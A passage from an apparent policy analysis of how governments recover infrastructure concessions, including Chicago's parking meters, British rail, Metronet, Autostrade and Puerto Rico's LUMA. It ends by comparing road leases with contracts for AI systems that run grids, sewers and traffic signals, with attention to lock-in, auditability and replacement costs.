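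Under the 2008 contract, any sale needs the city council's approval. The aldermen could wait this time, as they could not in 2008, and in June the council's Finance Committee postponed a hearing because members had received details of the deal only days earlier (Kiosk Marketplace, 2026). More than a dozen progressive aldermen said they would block the sale unless Stonepeak also sold Omni Air, a company that flew deportees for the US Department of Homeland Security. On 15 September, ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago aldermen say they've reached new parking meter deal, including profit share* (2026) reported that a group of aldermen had reached an agreement covering Omni Air and a share of the profits. Stonepeak announced the sale of Omni Air on 28 September, and the council approved the meter deal by 46 votes to 3 the next day.

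Stonepeak had no obligation under the lease to do any of this. The company it was buying was not in default, and the city had no right to reopen the terms. Omni Air had no connection with parking at all, so the aldermen's power to refuse is the obvious explanation for that concession. Under the amended contract, the city receives:

- $75 million when the sale closes
- 5% of the operator's net income each year, as the contract calculates it
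- 2% of the price of any future sale that the council approves
- more days for special events without compensation

City officials expect the profit share to bring in $376.2 million over 57 years. The early payments will probably be small, since 5% of net income in 2024 would have been only $1.7 million. Profits would have to grow by about 4% a year from there to reach the forecast. With that growth and a 7% discount rate, the whole stream is worth a little under $50 million today, less than the cash payment at closing. It could be worth less if Stonepeak borrows heavily and the contract lets it deduct the interest. The cash and the profit share together come to about 5% of the sale price. Chicago did better than Indiana, which got no share of the proceeds when its toll road lease changed hands in 2015, but Chicago's true-ups, rate increases and 2084 end date all remain.

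The council could not have withheld approval indefinitely. Before the vote, officials warned that missing the approval deadline could expose the city to millions of dollars in arbitration costs (Kwon, 2026, *Chicago parking meter vote expected Friday*). The right to approve a sale gave the city time and something to trade, but the city could not block a sale without risking those costs.

Stonepeak announced on 21 October 2026 that it had completed the purchase. It was the first change of ownership since the lease began more than 17 years earlier, and the council will not get another such chance to bargain until Stonepeak wants to sell.

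## How governments take a concession back, 2000 to 2026

Chicago tried to recover its parking meters by bidding for them alongside private buyers. Governments more often rely on rights in the contract. They can run the service themselves for a time, end the contract early and pay the compensation it requires, or wait for the term to run out.

### Running the service for a time

According to FHWA's *Model Public-Private Partnerships Toll Concessions Contract Guide* (2015), the authority can usually use its step-in right when the operator defaults, as well as for emergencies, safety risks and legal duties. A defaulting operator normally has a fixed time to fix the problem, called a cure period. If part of the road has closed or the operator has neglected certain safety duties, the authority will generally want the right to act without waiting.

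The authority can take over the whole project or only the affected part. It should tell the operator in advance what it plans to do and for how long, but in an emergency it can give notice afterwards. The operator must give the authority access, provide staff and not interfere. It must also get its subcontractors to accept the arrangement. In some Australian states, the operator gives the authority a power of attorney to act in its name. The authority doesn't have to step in, or to finish the repair if it does.

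When an authority steps in to run a concession, who pays depends on whether the operator was at fault. Suppose the authority normally pays the operator 10 a month for a tunnel. It steps in for a month and spends 5, while the operator saves 3 in running costs. If the operator was not at fault, it receives 7 and the authority bears its own costs. If the operator was at fault, a British-style contract also deducts the authority's 5, so the operator receives 2. Had the authority spent 9, the operator would owe it 2. Some French contracts cap the operator's bill, for example at 15% of the project's price, while the Dutch model adds a surcharge.

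When the authority steps in, it may fix a problem in a way that doesn't suit the rest of the operator's system, which may raise maintenance costs years later. Most contracts make the operator pay those costs if its default caused the step-in, and the authority pay them if the operator did nothing to cause it.

The authority can end a step-in on short notice, at least five working days in the World Bank's sample clause, and the operator then resumes work. If the original breach remains, the default procedure continues from where it stopped. The World Bank expects most step-ins to last from hours to weeks. If there is no prospect of handing the service back, the World Bank suggests using the termination rules instead.

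Lenders worry that an inexperienced authority will damage the project, so they may agree to a step-in right only if the authority has a record of delivering the service. A government that has let its own specialists go may therefore struggle to obtain the right.

### Why the lenders go first

Lenders are not usually parties to the concession contract, so they sign a separate direct agreement with the authority and the operator. When the operator defaults, the authority must notify the lenders and may not end the contract for an agreed period. FHWA describes what they can do in that time:

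- They can fix the problem themselves, for example by paying an overdue bill, without taking on the operator's liabilities.
- They can step in, or appoint a qualified firm to do so, and share full liability with the operator. They must first pay what the operator owes the authority.
- They can propose a replacement operator. If the authority approves it, the contract continues as if the default had not happened.

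Lenders that step in can also withdraw later, which almost always leads to termination. If a bankruptcy court cancels the contract, lenders can usually ask the authority for a new one on the same terms.

The authority accepts the delay partly because lenders would not finance the project otherwise. It also benefits because lenders are unlikely to recover everything after a termination, which gives them a strong reason to find a competent replacement, as Indiana's lenders did in 2015. The arrangement works less well during construction, when a lender's attempted repair could leave the authority worse off. FHWA notes that the authority may therefore allow repairs without liability for only part of the period.

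The lenders' priority mainly delays termination. It does not have to stop the authority from acting in an emergency. In Australia, lenders expressly put the authority's step-in rights ahead of their own enforcement rights.

### What the government owes

American toll contracts often use a points system to record an operator's failures. An operator with too many points may have to pay for closer monitoring, submit an improvement plan or pay damages. If it fails systematically, the state can end the contract.

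The termination payment then depends on who was responsible. Suppose an operator spent 100 on a road under a 25-year contract that is terminated after ten years. It still owes its lenders 60, and the road earns 9 a year after running costs. At 6% interest, repaying the loan over the remaining 15 years takes 6.2 a year, which leaves 2.8 for the shareholders. Discounted at the 12% return they expected, that income is worth 19 at termination.

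Contracts use several formulas after an operator's default. Suppose the operator has also neglected the road, which now needs repairs costing 25.

| Reason for ending the contract | How the parties calculate the payment | Payment | Lenders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's choice | Debt of 60, plus 19 for shareholders | 79 | 0 |
| Operator's default: share of debt | 80% of the debt | 48 | 12 |
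| Operator's default: market value | What a new operator would pay: 68 at a 10% discount rate, less repairs | 43 | 17 |
| Operator's default: book value | Cost less 10 years' depreciation (60), less repairs | 35 | 25 |

A fixed share of the debt is easy to calculate, so a government knows the price before it acts. But lenders receive 48 whether the road needs repairs of 5 or 50, so they have less reason to check its condition. The market-value method gives lenders that reason, but it needs other firms willing to bid. It can also reward a defaulting operator. Without the repair bill, the payment would be 68, and the shareholders would keep 8. Book value is risky for the government when few people use the road, because the government pays for what the operator spent even if the road earns almost nothing.

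### Handback at the end of the term

When a contract runs its full term, handback inspections and a repair reserve protect the authority. FHWA's *Availability Payment Concessions Public-Private Partnerships Model Contract Guide* (2015) also mentions letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay.

Suppose a survey five years before a concession ends finds necessary work that will cost 30. The operator might pay 10 a year into the reserve for three years and withdraw money as it completes the work. If the final inspection finds work worth 6 still to do, the authority keeps 6 from the reserve. An independent inspection matters because the reserve will be the wrong size if the survey is inaccurate.

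When a government ends a concession early, the survey usually has not taken place and the reserve is empty, so the government has to find out what condition the system is in while taking it over.

### Britain's railways: a state company on standby

Britain privatised its railways in the 1990s and awarded private firms franchises to run passenger services for limited periods. The firms usually leased their trains, and since 2002 the publicly controlled Network Rail has owned the track. Under the Railways Act 1993, the government must keep services running if a franchise fails, a role known as operator of last resort.

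The British government has taken back the main line from London to Edinburgh twice. National Express won the franchise in 2007 and promised the government £1.4 billion, but revenue fell short during the recession. In July 2009 the government announced that it would take over, and a state company began running the trains that November. In March 2015 the line went to a company owned by Stagecoach and Virgin, which promised £3.3 billion over eight years but had also bid too much. On 16 May 2018 ministers announced that the franchise would end, and 39 days later another state company, LNER, was running the trains.

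The staff and leased trains moved to LNER, and the staff kept their existing terms of employment. The franchise holder had built almost nothing, so there was no large termination payment to negotiate. Its owners lost about £200 million. The government lost most of the payments they had promised in their bid, though much of that money was never likely to be paid.

The state also took over Northern in 2020, Southeastern in 2021 and TransPennine Express in 2023. Southeastern lost its contract after failing to declare more than £25 million that it owed the government. A 2024 law made public operation the default as the remaining contracts ended, beginning with South Western Railway in May 2025.

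### Metronet, 2007

In 2003 a private company, Metronet, took on two 30-year contracts to maintain and renew about two-thirds of the London Underground. London Underground, by then part of the city's transport authority, Transport for London, still ran the trains. Metronet's five owners were also its main suppliers, and it gave them much of the work without competition. Costs rose well above its forecasts. In July 2007 it asked for £551 million in extra payments, and the contracts' arbiter provisionally allowed £121 million. Metronet became insolvent two days later.

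Under a 1999 law, a special insolvency procedure for the Underground contracts put keeping the system running ahead of repaying creditors. Transport for London paid for the work during the insolvency, and the trains ran throughout. It took over the company's staff and contracts in May 2008, ten months after the failure.

The price was also largely fixed, because London Underground had guaranteed 95% of Metronet's debt. The government provided £1.7 billion to repay that debt. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, put the actual loss to taxpayers at £170 million to £410 million, because much of the borrowed money had paid for work that the Underground still needed.

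The guarantee made the concession easier to end but probably also more likely to fail. With only 5% of their money at risk, the lenders had little reason to challenge Metronet's spending or replace its managers. Direct agreements give lenders the first chance to rescue a project on the assumption that they have a lot to lose.

### The Morandi bridge, 2018

On 14 August 2018 a motorway bridge in Genoa collapsed, killing 43 people. The operator, Autostrade per l'Italia, ran about half of Italy's toll motorways under a concession due to end in 2038. Within days, the government said it would cancel the contract.

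Under the contract, if the state revoked the concession, it would owe Autostrade most of the profit the company expected to make by 2038, even after a serious breach by the company. Common estimates were above €20 billion. At the end of 2019, the government changed the law to reduce the payment to roughly the value of investments not yet written off, about €7 billion. Autostrade and its parent company, Atlantia, objected that the state had rewritten a signed contract.

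Neither side tested the new rule. In July 2020 they agreed in principle that Atlantia would leave. In May 2022, three years and nine months after the collapse, a group led by the state investment bank bought Atlantia's 88% share of Autostrade for about €8.2 billion. The private investment firms Blackstone and Macquarie held just under half of the group. Autostrade also agreed to pay €3.4 billion in compensation and other measures.

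The government replaced the bridge much faster. It appointed Genoa's mayor as special commissioner, excluded Autostrade from the work and made the company pay for it. The new bridge opened in August 2020. This was close to a step-in limited to one asset. The state could do this because it could find other builders and did not need to settle the value of 20 years of tolls first.

### Azurix's claim against Argentina

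Azurix gave up its water concession in the province of Buenos Aires in 2002. The province blamed the company and created a public utility, which took over the same month. Azurix sought arbitration under an investment treaty between Argentina and the United States.

Azurix claimed more than $600 million. In 2006 the arbitrators awarded it $165 million plus interest, finding that the province had treated it unfairly. Officials had interfered with tariffs and, after an algae outbreak in a reservoir, encouraged customers not to pay their bills. The arbitrators rejected most of the claim because they thought no well-informed investor would have paid as much for the concession as Azurix did. They counted no more than a third of its upfront payment towards the concession's value.

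Argentina failed to overturn the award in 2009 and settled in 2013 by issuing bonds at a discount. Guasch had praised the province for refusing to renegotiate, and the award did not penalise it for that alone. The officials' other conduct made the exit expensive, and the national government was liable for it.

### Puerto Rico and LUMA

LUMA Energy, a consortium of the Canadian firm ATCO and the American firm Quanta Services, took over Puerto Rico's electricity grid in June 2021, though the public utility, PREPA, still owns it. *Puerto Rico Supreme Court cancels key power contract* (Coto, 2026) reports that LUMA inherited infrastructure crumbling after decades of neglect and mismanagement.

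The 15-year main contract never took effect because PREPA was bankrupt and had not restructured its debts. A supplementary agreement covered the waiting period, and the government extended it by letter when it was about to expire in November 2022. Governor Jenniffer González, who had campaigned on cancelling the contract, argued that the letter gave LUMA control indefinitely. The government sued in December 2025. González also complained that LUMA had recovered only about $550 million from the federal disaster agency, out of nearly $11 billion available to rebuild the grid.

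On 25 November 2026 Puerto Rico's Supreme Court ruled five to four against LUMA. The majority decided that the letter had substantially changed the original terms and so needed the same approvals as the original contract (Velez Gonzalez 2026, *Puerto Rico Supreme Court cancels LUMA Energy's contract*). The letter lacked the votes of two public-interest board members and a certificate from the energy regulator. The court also found that the extension exceeded the legal limits on the length of such contracts. It ordered a transition to a new operator within a year.

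The majority based its ruling on the way an earlier government had extended the contract, so the ruling did not establish that LUMA had run the grid badly. This could affect the cost of leaving. A former consumer affairs secretary told Radio Isla's *Esto nos va a costar* (2026) that the original contract, including its exit terms, remains valid. She said LUMA can refuse to start the transition unless the government has $44.5 million in cash, and can add 10% to the cost of the staff it uses. A lower court still has to decide whether LUMA is also owed a termination fee, which she put at $145 million.

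In October LUMA's president had given the Supreme Court a sworn estimate of $1.3 billion for the whole exit. Noticias en Línea Puerto Rico's *Cancelar el contrato de LUMA le costará a Puerto Rico $1,300 millones* (2026) lists the items:

| Item | Millions of dollars | Is it a cost of leaving? |
|---|---|---|
| Termination fee | 143.3 | Yes, if the court upholds it |
| LUMA's 12-month exit | 117.8 | Yes |
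| Bringing in a successor | 117.8 | Yes |
| Cash PREPA must hold in service accounts | 588.3 | Mostly no: PREPA would hold the money, not lose it |
| Unpaid bills from suppliers | 347.1 | Mostly no: somebody owes these even if LUMA stays |
| New signs, badges and uniforms | about 8 | Yes |
| Higher insurance | about 5 a year | Possibly |

The governor called the estimate "false" (Rivera Sánchez, 2026, *Governor Jenniffer González says estimated cost of canceling LUMA Energy contract*). The items that are clearly costs of leaving come to about $390 million, less than a third of the total, or about $250 million without the disputed fee. A bankrupt utility could still struggle to find the other $935 million at short notice.

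LUMA also warned that changing operators could put $6.2 billion of federal money for 279 projects at risk. This risk is harder to assess because it depends on whether federal agencies would let a successor continue the projects.

The more serious difficulty is finding someone else to run the grid. Many of PREPA's workers took other government jobs in 2021 instead of joining LUMA. The government suggested that PREPA could run the grid temporarily, but LUMA replied that the utility lacked the staff and equipment. LUMA has an interest in saying so, but the federal board that oversees Puerto Rico's finances also told the court in October that LUMA was currently the only option (Guillama Capella, 2026, *LUMA es actualmente la única opción*).

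The court's deadline is probably too short. LUMA's president estimated that a competitive selection would take about two years, and experts interviewed in *One year won't be enough* (Guillama Capella, 2026) also doubted the timetable. The newspaper report *LUMA Energy successors sought* (González, 2026) cites sources who expect a new operator to ask for more money and guarantees. The government will name the interested firms only when the ruling is final, according to *Puerto Rico Will Name Firms to Run Its Grid* (The Rio Times, 2026).

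That may take some time, since LUMA plans to ask the court to reconsider (Rivera Clemente, 2026, *LUMA Energy pedirá reconsideración al Supremo*). In early December the governor appointed a transition committee that includes former PREPA executives (Torres Nieves, 2026, *Jenniffer González appoints transition committee*). LUMA's president expects a contentious transition but is open to staying longer (Guillama Capella, 2026, *Presidenta de LUMA Energy anticipa transición contenciosa*). If no successor is ready by November 2027, the government may have to ask the company it removed for an extension, and LUMA could then set a high price.

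### Quick and slow takeovers

| Case | Time until a new operator or owner took over | Staff transferred? | Public body able to run it? | Price known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London–Edinburgh trains, 2018 | 39 days after the announcement | Yes | Yes | Yes, and small |
| Metronet, 2007 | 10 months after insolvency | Yes | Yes | Largely |
| Azurix, 2002 | Same month as termination | Yes | New provincial company | No; settled in 2013 |
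| Autostrade, 2018 | 45 months after the collapse | Yes, with the company | Partly | Yes, but the state refused to pay it |
| LUMA, 2025 | Up to 23 months after the lawsuit, if the court's deadline holds | Not settled | No | Partly |

Public ownership doesn't explain the differences, because the track, the Underground, the motorways, the water system and the grid all belonged to public bodies. Ownership prevented the operators from selling or removing the assets, but a government can own a grid and still lack people who can run it.

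Staff seem to matter most for continuity. Where governments took concessions back quickly, the same people were working for a new employer the next day and brought their knowledge with them. Knowledge held in software would transfer only if the contract provided for it. Puerto Rico's government would need LUMA's workers to make the same move, but it has no experienced organisation of its own for them to join.

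The price of taking back a concession matters most when the operator has invested heavily or expects large profits. Italy already had a public road company, Anas, that could probably have run the motorways, but the government would have owed more than €20 billion under the original contract. Knowing the price helps only if the government can afford it. The Azurix case shows that a government can also take over first and dispute compensation later, as long as it accepts that arbitrators may decide the amount.

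Five cases are too few to show how much each factor contributes. Apart from preparation, the rail takeovers were also easier because a franchise to run leased trains on public track involves far less capital than a motorway network.

### Should the public body have kept the job?

A government that runs a service throughout never has to pay to get it back. It keeps its engineers, can change a bus route or a tariff without compensating anyone, and can usually borrow more cheaply than a private company. The state company that ran the London–Edinburgh line from 2009 to 2015 paid the government about £1 billion. Paris let its contracts with two private water firms expire at the end of 2009 and so avoided a termination payment. The city reported saving about €35 million in the first year of public operation and cut the price of water by 8% in 2011.

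But public operators fail too. PREPA, Puerto Rico's public power utility, let the grid decay, went bankrupt in 2017 and then took months to restore power after Hurricane Maria. The island turned to a private operator largely because of that record. In Britain, trains on the Northern network remained unreliable for years after the state took over, partly because the new operator inherited the same staffing agreements and crowded tracks.

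The best-known evidence for private operation comes from Argentina. *Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, 2005) compared towns that privatised their water services in the 1990s with towns that did not. It found that child mortality fell by about 8% where private firms took over, and by about 26% in the poorest areas. Deaths from causes unrelated to water did not change, which makes it more likely that better water was responsible. The private operators replaced public utilities that had invested very little, so the study does not show that a city with a good public utility should privatise it.

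Lenders charge governments less partly because taxpayers will cover the losses, as Indiana's would have done if the state had borrowed against the toll road itself. The lower rate is therefore also a weaker argument for public borrowing than it appears. A private operator's higher cost of capital is worth paying only if its investors bear the losses, and Metronet's lenders mostly did not.

A government can also keep a working public operator alongside the private ones it hires. This costs money, and a public operator with nothing to run would soon lose its skills. Britain's public operator has managed railways since 2018, so when Northern failed in 2020, the government already had managers running trains. PREPA has not run Puerto Rico's grid since 2021, and its experience becomes less useful with each year under a private operator.

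## AI in the control room, and how it differs from a road lease

Puerto Rico has a court ruling against the company that runs its grid, but still needs a capable replacement. If AI controllers ran the grid, the government would also need the software, the data behind it and people who understood both. The closest evidence on how replacing an AI operator might go comes from the AI that utilities and cities already use, and from older software contracts.

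### An autopilot on the Swiss grid

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. When they differ, the grid operator pays power plants to produce more or less, and this correction is called control energy. Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, uses an AI tool called Optimizer Autopilot to forecast how much control energy it will need and buy the cheapest offers.

The tool began as several master's theses and at first only gave advice. According to Steiner's article on Swissgrid's website, *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, control-room staff were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took too much of their time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help them use it more. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid let the tool act by itself, and operators now check the results afterwards. The tool activates control energy automatically only up to a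 certain threshold (Swissgrid, 2026), a limit Steiner does not mention.

Swissgrid says the tool saved about €20 million in 2025. That would be roughly a tenth of what it would otherwise have spent on control energy, but the company does not explain how it calculated the saving. It has also credited the tool with part of a 22% fall in activations of one kind of control energy over the first ten months of 2025. In the same press release, Swissgrid (2026) called better solar forecasts a key reason for the improvement.

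Independent figures from ElCom, the Swiss electricity regulator, are consistent with Swissgrid's figure of €20 million in savings but cannot confirm it. ElCom's *Besondere Ereignisse in der Regelzone Schweiz im Jahr 2025* (2026) estimates that imbalances cost €388 million in 2024 and €281 million in 2025. A saving of €20 million would be about a fifth of that fall. But the imbalances also shrank, and the number of quarter-hours with a gap of more than 1,000 megawatts fell from 40 to none. The tool chooses how to correct a gap, so it cannot account for the drop in large ones. Switzerland had also introduced a price ceiling on some offers in March 2025 and was improving its solar data.

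Swissgrid built the tool itself, so it has the model, the data and the people who know how it works. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, is bringing in outsiders for similar work. *The Volta programme* describes NESO's projects with several partners, including Tapestry, part of the innovation lab of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

### Sewers and traffic signals

The AI in a new American wastewater project will only advise operators. According to *Stantec Partners With WSSC Water And Prince William Water* (Water Online, 2026), a press release from the engineering firm leading the project, Stantec and a specialist AI firm will turn treatment data from a plant in Maryland and another in Virginia into guidance. The utilities keep ownership of their data, but the release does not specify who will own the models. The 31-month project is due to finish in late 2028, and there are no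 results yet.

South Bend, Indiana, has gone further, using sensors and automated gates since about 2008 to hold stormwater in parts of its sewers that still have room. The city reports about 70% less sewage overflowing into its river, although it was also doing ordinary sewer works during those years. In 2021 a revised agreement with the federal government cut the city's required spending on sewers by more than $400 million, which suggests that federal officials found at least some of the improvement credible. The software came from EmNet, a firm with roots at a local university. The water technology company Xylem bought EmNet in 2018.

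Pittsburgh's traffic signals have a similar history. Surtrac, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, plans the green times at each junction from the traffic its detectors pick up and sends the plan to neighbouring junctions, without anyone approving the individual changes. In a 2012 trial at nine junctions, its developers measured travel times about 25% shorter and waits about 40% shorter than under the old timings. The university's spin-off company sold the business to Miovision, a Canadian firm, in 2022.

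Google's Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps to recommend new signal timings, and a city's engineers decide whether to adopt them. Google says the new timings could reduce stops at a junction by up to 30%. If a city stops using Green Light, it keeps its signals and engineers, but Google still has the data and the model.

| System | What the AI does | Who holds the model and data | Result | Who reported it |
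|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss grid | Acts, up to a threshold | The grid operator | €20 million saved in 2025 | The grid operator |
| Maryland and Virginia wastewater | Advises | Utilities own the data; outside firms supply the AI | None yet | – |
| South Bend sewers | Acts | A vendor's software, on the city's network | About 70% less overflow | The city |
| Pittsburgh signals | Acts | A vendor's software, on the city's signals | About 25% shorter journeys | The developers |
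| Green Light | Advises | Google | Up to 30% fewer stops | Google |

Each result comes from an organisation that built, sold or bought the system. The results may still be right, and shorter journeys and cleaner rivers are easier to check than most claims about software. But a government deciding whether to hire an AI operator has very little independent evidence. Sponsored material is even weaker evidence. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* (2026), a collection from a trade publication, includes a sponsored article that promotes AI for utilities' customer service but gives no measured results.

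South Bend and Pittsburgh also now depend on companies they did not originally choose. Chicago had the right to approve the sale of its parking meter company, but a city that buys software may not have asked for such a right.

### Who can say what the software did?

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), published in Utility Dive on 22 October 2026, quotes an expert who thought that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. The article also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use. The expert's judgement is not based on a survey, but other evidence points the same way. New York's utility regulator, which opened an inquiry in September, said that the extent of AI use in the state's utilities was still unclear.

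The Utility Dive collection also covers a survey of 1,889 organisations in 60 industries. About three-quarters said they did not fully oversee what AI tools' accounts were doing in their systems, and 41% let AI agents use sensitive data and perform vital tasks. The security company Netwrix, which ran the survey, sells products for managing such accounts, so it benefits from alarming answers. The figures cover offices and shops as well as utilities.

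Engineers seem to regard good records as a practical need. After an AI workshop, Britain's energy regulator reported that engineers must understand how a system reaches its results, and with what confidence, before they can use it safely (Ofgem, 2026). The report lists auditability as an operational requirement.

A government that hires an AI operator also needs records to settle disputes about money. If a pump runs at the wrong speed overnight, the cause might be a bad command from the software, a false sensor reading or a late instruction from the authority. Without a log of the inputs, the software version and the command, the government would struggle to challenge the operator's explanation.

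Some public bodies disclose little about their use of AI. Santee Cooper, a power and water utility owned by the state of South Carolina, is using a Google platform for financial planning and plans to let AI agents run some processes autonomously. It declined to tell journalists which processes, or what the software cost. Its managers say accountability will stay with people, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing what the agents do.

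### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, roughly a third of the city. Traffic signals went dark, and some driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, stopped in the road. Waymo suspended the service that evening and restarted it the next day.

Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. This was a sensible precaution in an ordinary week, but during the power cut so many cars asked at once that the answers came late. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most of the crossings went well, but the delays blocked streets when the outage had already disrupted traffic.

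Waymo's remote staff could respond to the cars' requests for guidance, and its crews could collect the cars. Police and firefighters could move stopped cars only one at a time. The city could not order the fleet off the road, because the permits come from two state agencies. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked him or her to take the cars off the road. The company agreed, but San Francisco had no contract requiring it to.

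Silicon Valley Power, a utility in nearby Santa Clara, is trying to avoid that position. It plans to test software that signals an Nvidia data centre to use less electricity when the grid is under strain. It told Utility Dive that a data centre wanting a faster connection must also give the utility full control of the breaker that supplies it. The breaker would work even if the software failed, but data centres dislike the idea because a sudden cut could damage expensive equipment.

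Robotaxis are only a loose comparison for an AI operator because they are not a public system under contract. But any automated service that relies on a few people for unusual cases could have the same problem. A staff large enough to handle these cases one at a time may be too small when a storm or power cut causes hundreds at once.

### Replacing the concrete

A road lease and a contract with an AI operator can set the same performance targets and penalties. They differ mostly in what a successor would need to take over and how quickly the service can change.

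| Feature | Road lease | AI operator |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost of leaving | Compensation for the firm's investment and expected profit | Replacing data, connections and staff knowledge |
| What the firm could withhold | Very little, since the road stays | The software, the model and possibly the operating records |
| How fast the service can change | Over years | With each update |
| How the authority checks quality | Inspects the surface and structures | Tests behaviour and reads the logs |
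| Effect of a failure elsewhere | Usually none | Possibly the same failure in every city with the same software |
| Time needed to recover the investment | Decades | Probably a few years |

Operating data gives the existing firm an advantage at renewal. A firm that has run a city's pumps for five years has tuned its controllers on records of that city's storms, leaks and holidays. A rival without those records would start with a cruder system, and its bid would have to allow for poor performance in the first winter.

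An AI controller also has to read sensors and send commands to pumps or signals, often through decades-old equipment. In a Utility Dive opinion article, Sean Burri, an engineer at the American power company Dominion Energy, says that many utilities' control systems cannot handle the data modern AI needs. In his experience, the projects that worked were those that fitted AI into existing operations and involved frontline staff, not those with the most sophisticated models. If he is right, the model would be easy to replace. A new supplier would spend more rebuilding the connections, the cleaned-up data and the changed working habits.

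Losing its own staff can also lock an authority in. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that governments that replace administrators with AI find it harder to reverse the decision because the people who could take the work back have gone. They call this pattern "failure by success", since good early results encourage more delegation. Their evidence is a British survey experiment that used descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Describing the efficiency gains from AI raised trust in government but reduced people's sense of control. Describing the risks, including dependence on the system, sharply lowered both. The experiment measured opinions, so it cannot show how often governments become dependent.

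A city could not hire a model that the firm owned in the way it could at least try to hire the experienced cable staff Williamson described.

Updating the model also makes a controller's past performance a weaker guide to what it will do next, even if it has run well for two years. The operator may not choose when the model changes, because firms that host AI models usually retire old versions after a while. An authority that was happy with the service could therefore lose the model behind it.

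Shared software can also fail in many places at once. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including those of airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. Cintra and Macquarie ran both the Chicago Skyway and the Indiana Toll Road, and a cracked bridge on one would have had no effect on the other. A firm running signals for 40 cities could disrupt all of them on the same morning, and would have to decide which city to help first. Participants in Ofgem's workshop also worried that one customer's confidential data could leak to another in the same cloud system.

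### Thirty years of Horizon

The best-known case of software lock-in in British government began as a kind of concession. In 1996 the Post Office and the agency that paid state benefits hired ICL, a computer company controlled by Fujitsu, to finance, build and run a system for post office branches. ICL was to earn its money from transactions. The government abandoned the benefits part in 1999, and the Post Office kept the rest, an accounting system called Horizon.

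Errors in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, made it look as though money was missing from branches. The Post Office trusted the system's figures and prosecuted the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases brought by the Post Office and other prosecutors. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's errors could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash convictions.

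The Post Office had trouble checking Horizon for itself and relied on Fujitsu's engineers to say whether it was working. Some of those engineers gave evidence in the prosecutions. Fujitsu held the detailed transaction records, and the contract limited how many requests the Post Office could make each year before paying extra. Although Horizon used ordinary software that an engineer could read line by line, the Post Office could not, or did not, establish what the system had done, and a learned model would be harder to examine.

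Leaving Fujitsu proved just as hard. The Post Office hired IBM to replace much of the Horizon system and cancelled the project in 2016. It later gave up on moving Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to Amazon's cloud. It then tried to build its own replacement, and the estimated cost rose from about £180 million to more than £1 billion. Meanwhile it repeatedly extended Fujitsu's contract, in recent years usually by a year at a time, at about £40 million a year. It continued to do so after January 2024, when a Fujitsu director told MPs that the company had a moral obligation to help compensate the victims.

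Post Office branches were still using Horizon in 2026, thirty years after the original contract. That is as long as a typical road concession, although nobody had agreed to a thirty-year term. The short extensions gave the Post Office very little bargaining power, because it had no other system to switch to when each one ran out.

Horizon is an extreme case, as Oakland was for cable television, so it does not show how often software contracts end this way. Poor management at the Post Office explains some of the failed attempts to replace Horizon. Public bodies often replace accounting and payroll systems without making the news.

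### Why the lock-in may be weaker

AI operators will arguably be easier to replace than toll road companies, partly because they invest less up front. The Indiana Toll Road's investors paid $3.8 billion and needed decades of tolls to recover it. An AI operator that runs pumps the city already owns pays for software, connections and staff, and could probably recover the cost in a few years. The contract can therefore be short, and ending it early should cost far less than the €20 billion Italy would have owed Autostrade.

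The Swiss autopilot supports this view. Swissgrid, a public network company, developed the tool from students' research and took about five months to go from using it for advice to letting it operate automatically. A water utility that could do the same would have a credible alternative to any outside firm, though most utilities are smaller than Swissgrid and few have developers like its own.

Competition may also be stronger than in the markets Williamson studied. Several large companies release better models every few months, and other firms offer models that a utility can run on its own computers. A leased road does not become obsolete because a rival has invented a better one. AI tools also make it cheaper to rewrite old software, so a replacement for Horizon would probably cost less today than ten years ago. Data may be less of an obstacle too if a new model needs fewer local records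 to perform well.

Suppose a city is choosing a firm to run its pumps for the next three years. A rival would charge 10 a year, but switching would cost the city 12 to connect the new system, test it beside the old one and train staff. Spread over three years, that adds 4 a year to the rival's price, so the existing firm can charge up to 14 a year before switching becomes cheaper.

| Cost of changing firms | Most the existing firm can charge per year, three-year renewal | Ten-year renewal |
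|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| 1.5 | 10.5 | 10.15 |

A short contract limits overcharging only if changing firms is also inexpensive. If changing firms stays expensive, a firm on a three-year contract can ask for more every three years, as Fujitsu could at each extension.

Better rivals also limit what the existing firm can charge. If the rival's system were worth 2 a year more to the city, the most the existing firm could charge in the first row would fall from 14 to 12. But this works only if the existing firm cannot get the better model. An AI operator that buys its models from a large AI company can switch to a new one as easily as its competitors can, so the city gets the improvement but the operator is no easier to replace. Rapid progress in models therefore weakens a firm's hold on the city much more if the firm is tied to its own model than if its advantage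 is its connections to the pumps.

### Measuring, replacing and taking over

Delegating to a private operator works best when the authority can measure quality, has a credible alternative and can pass the assets to a successor at a reasonable price. AI operators meet some of these conditions better than road companies do, and others less well.

Ordinary performance should be easy to measure. Sensors already record water pressure, sewer overflows and waiting times at junctions, often every few seconds, so an operator would have trouble hiding a steady decline. Explaining a change is harder, as the Swiss figures show, and judging how a system will handle rare events is harder still. An authority that had judged the robotaxis by a normal week in San Francisco would have learned almost nothing about how they would behave when a third of the city lost power. It would need to test for such events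 in advance and repeat the tests after every important update.

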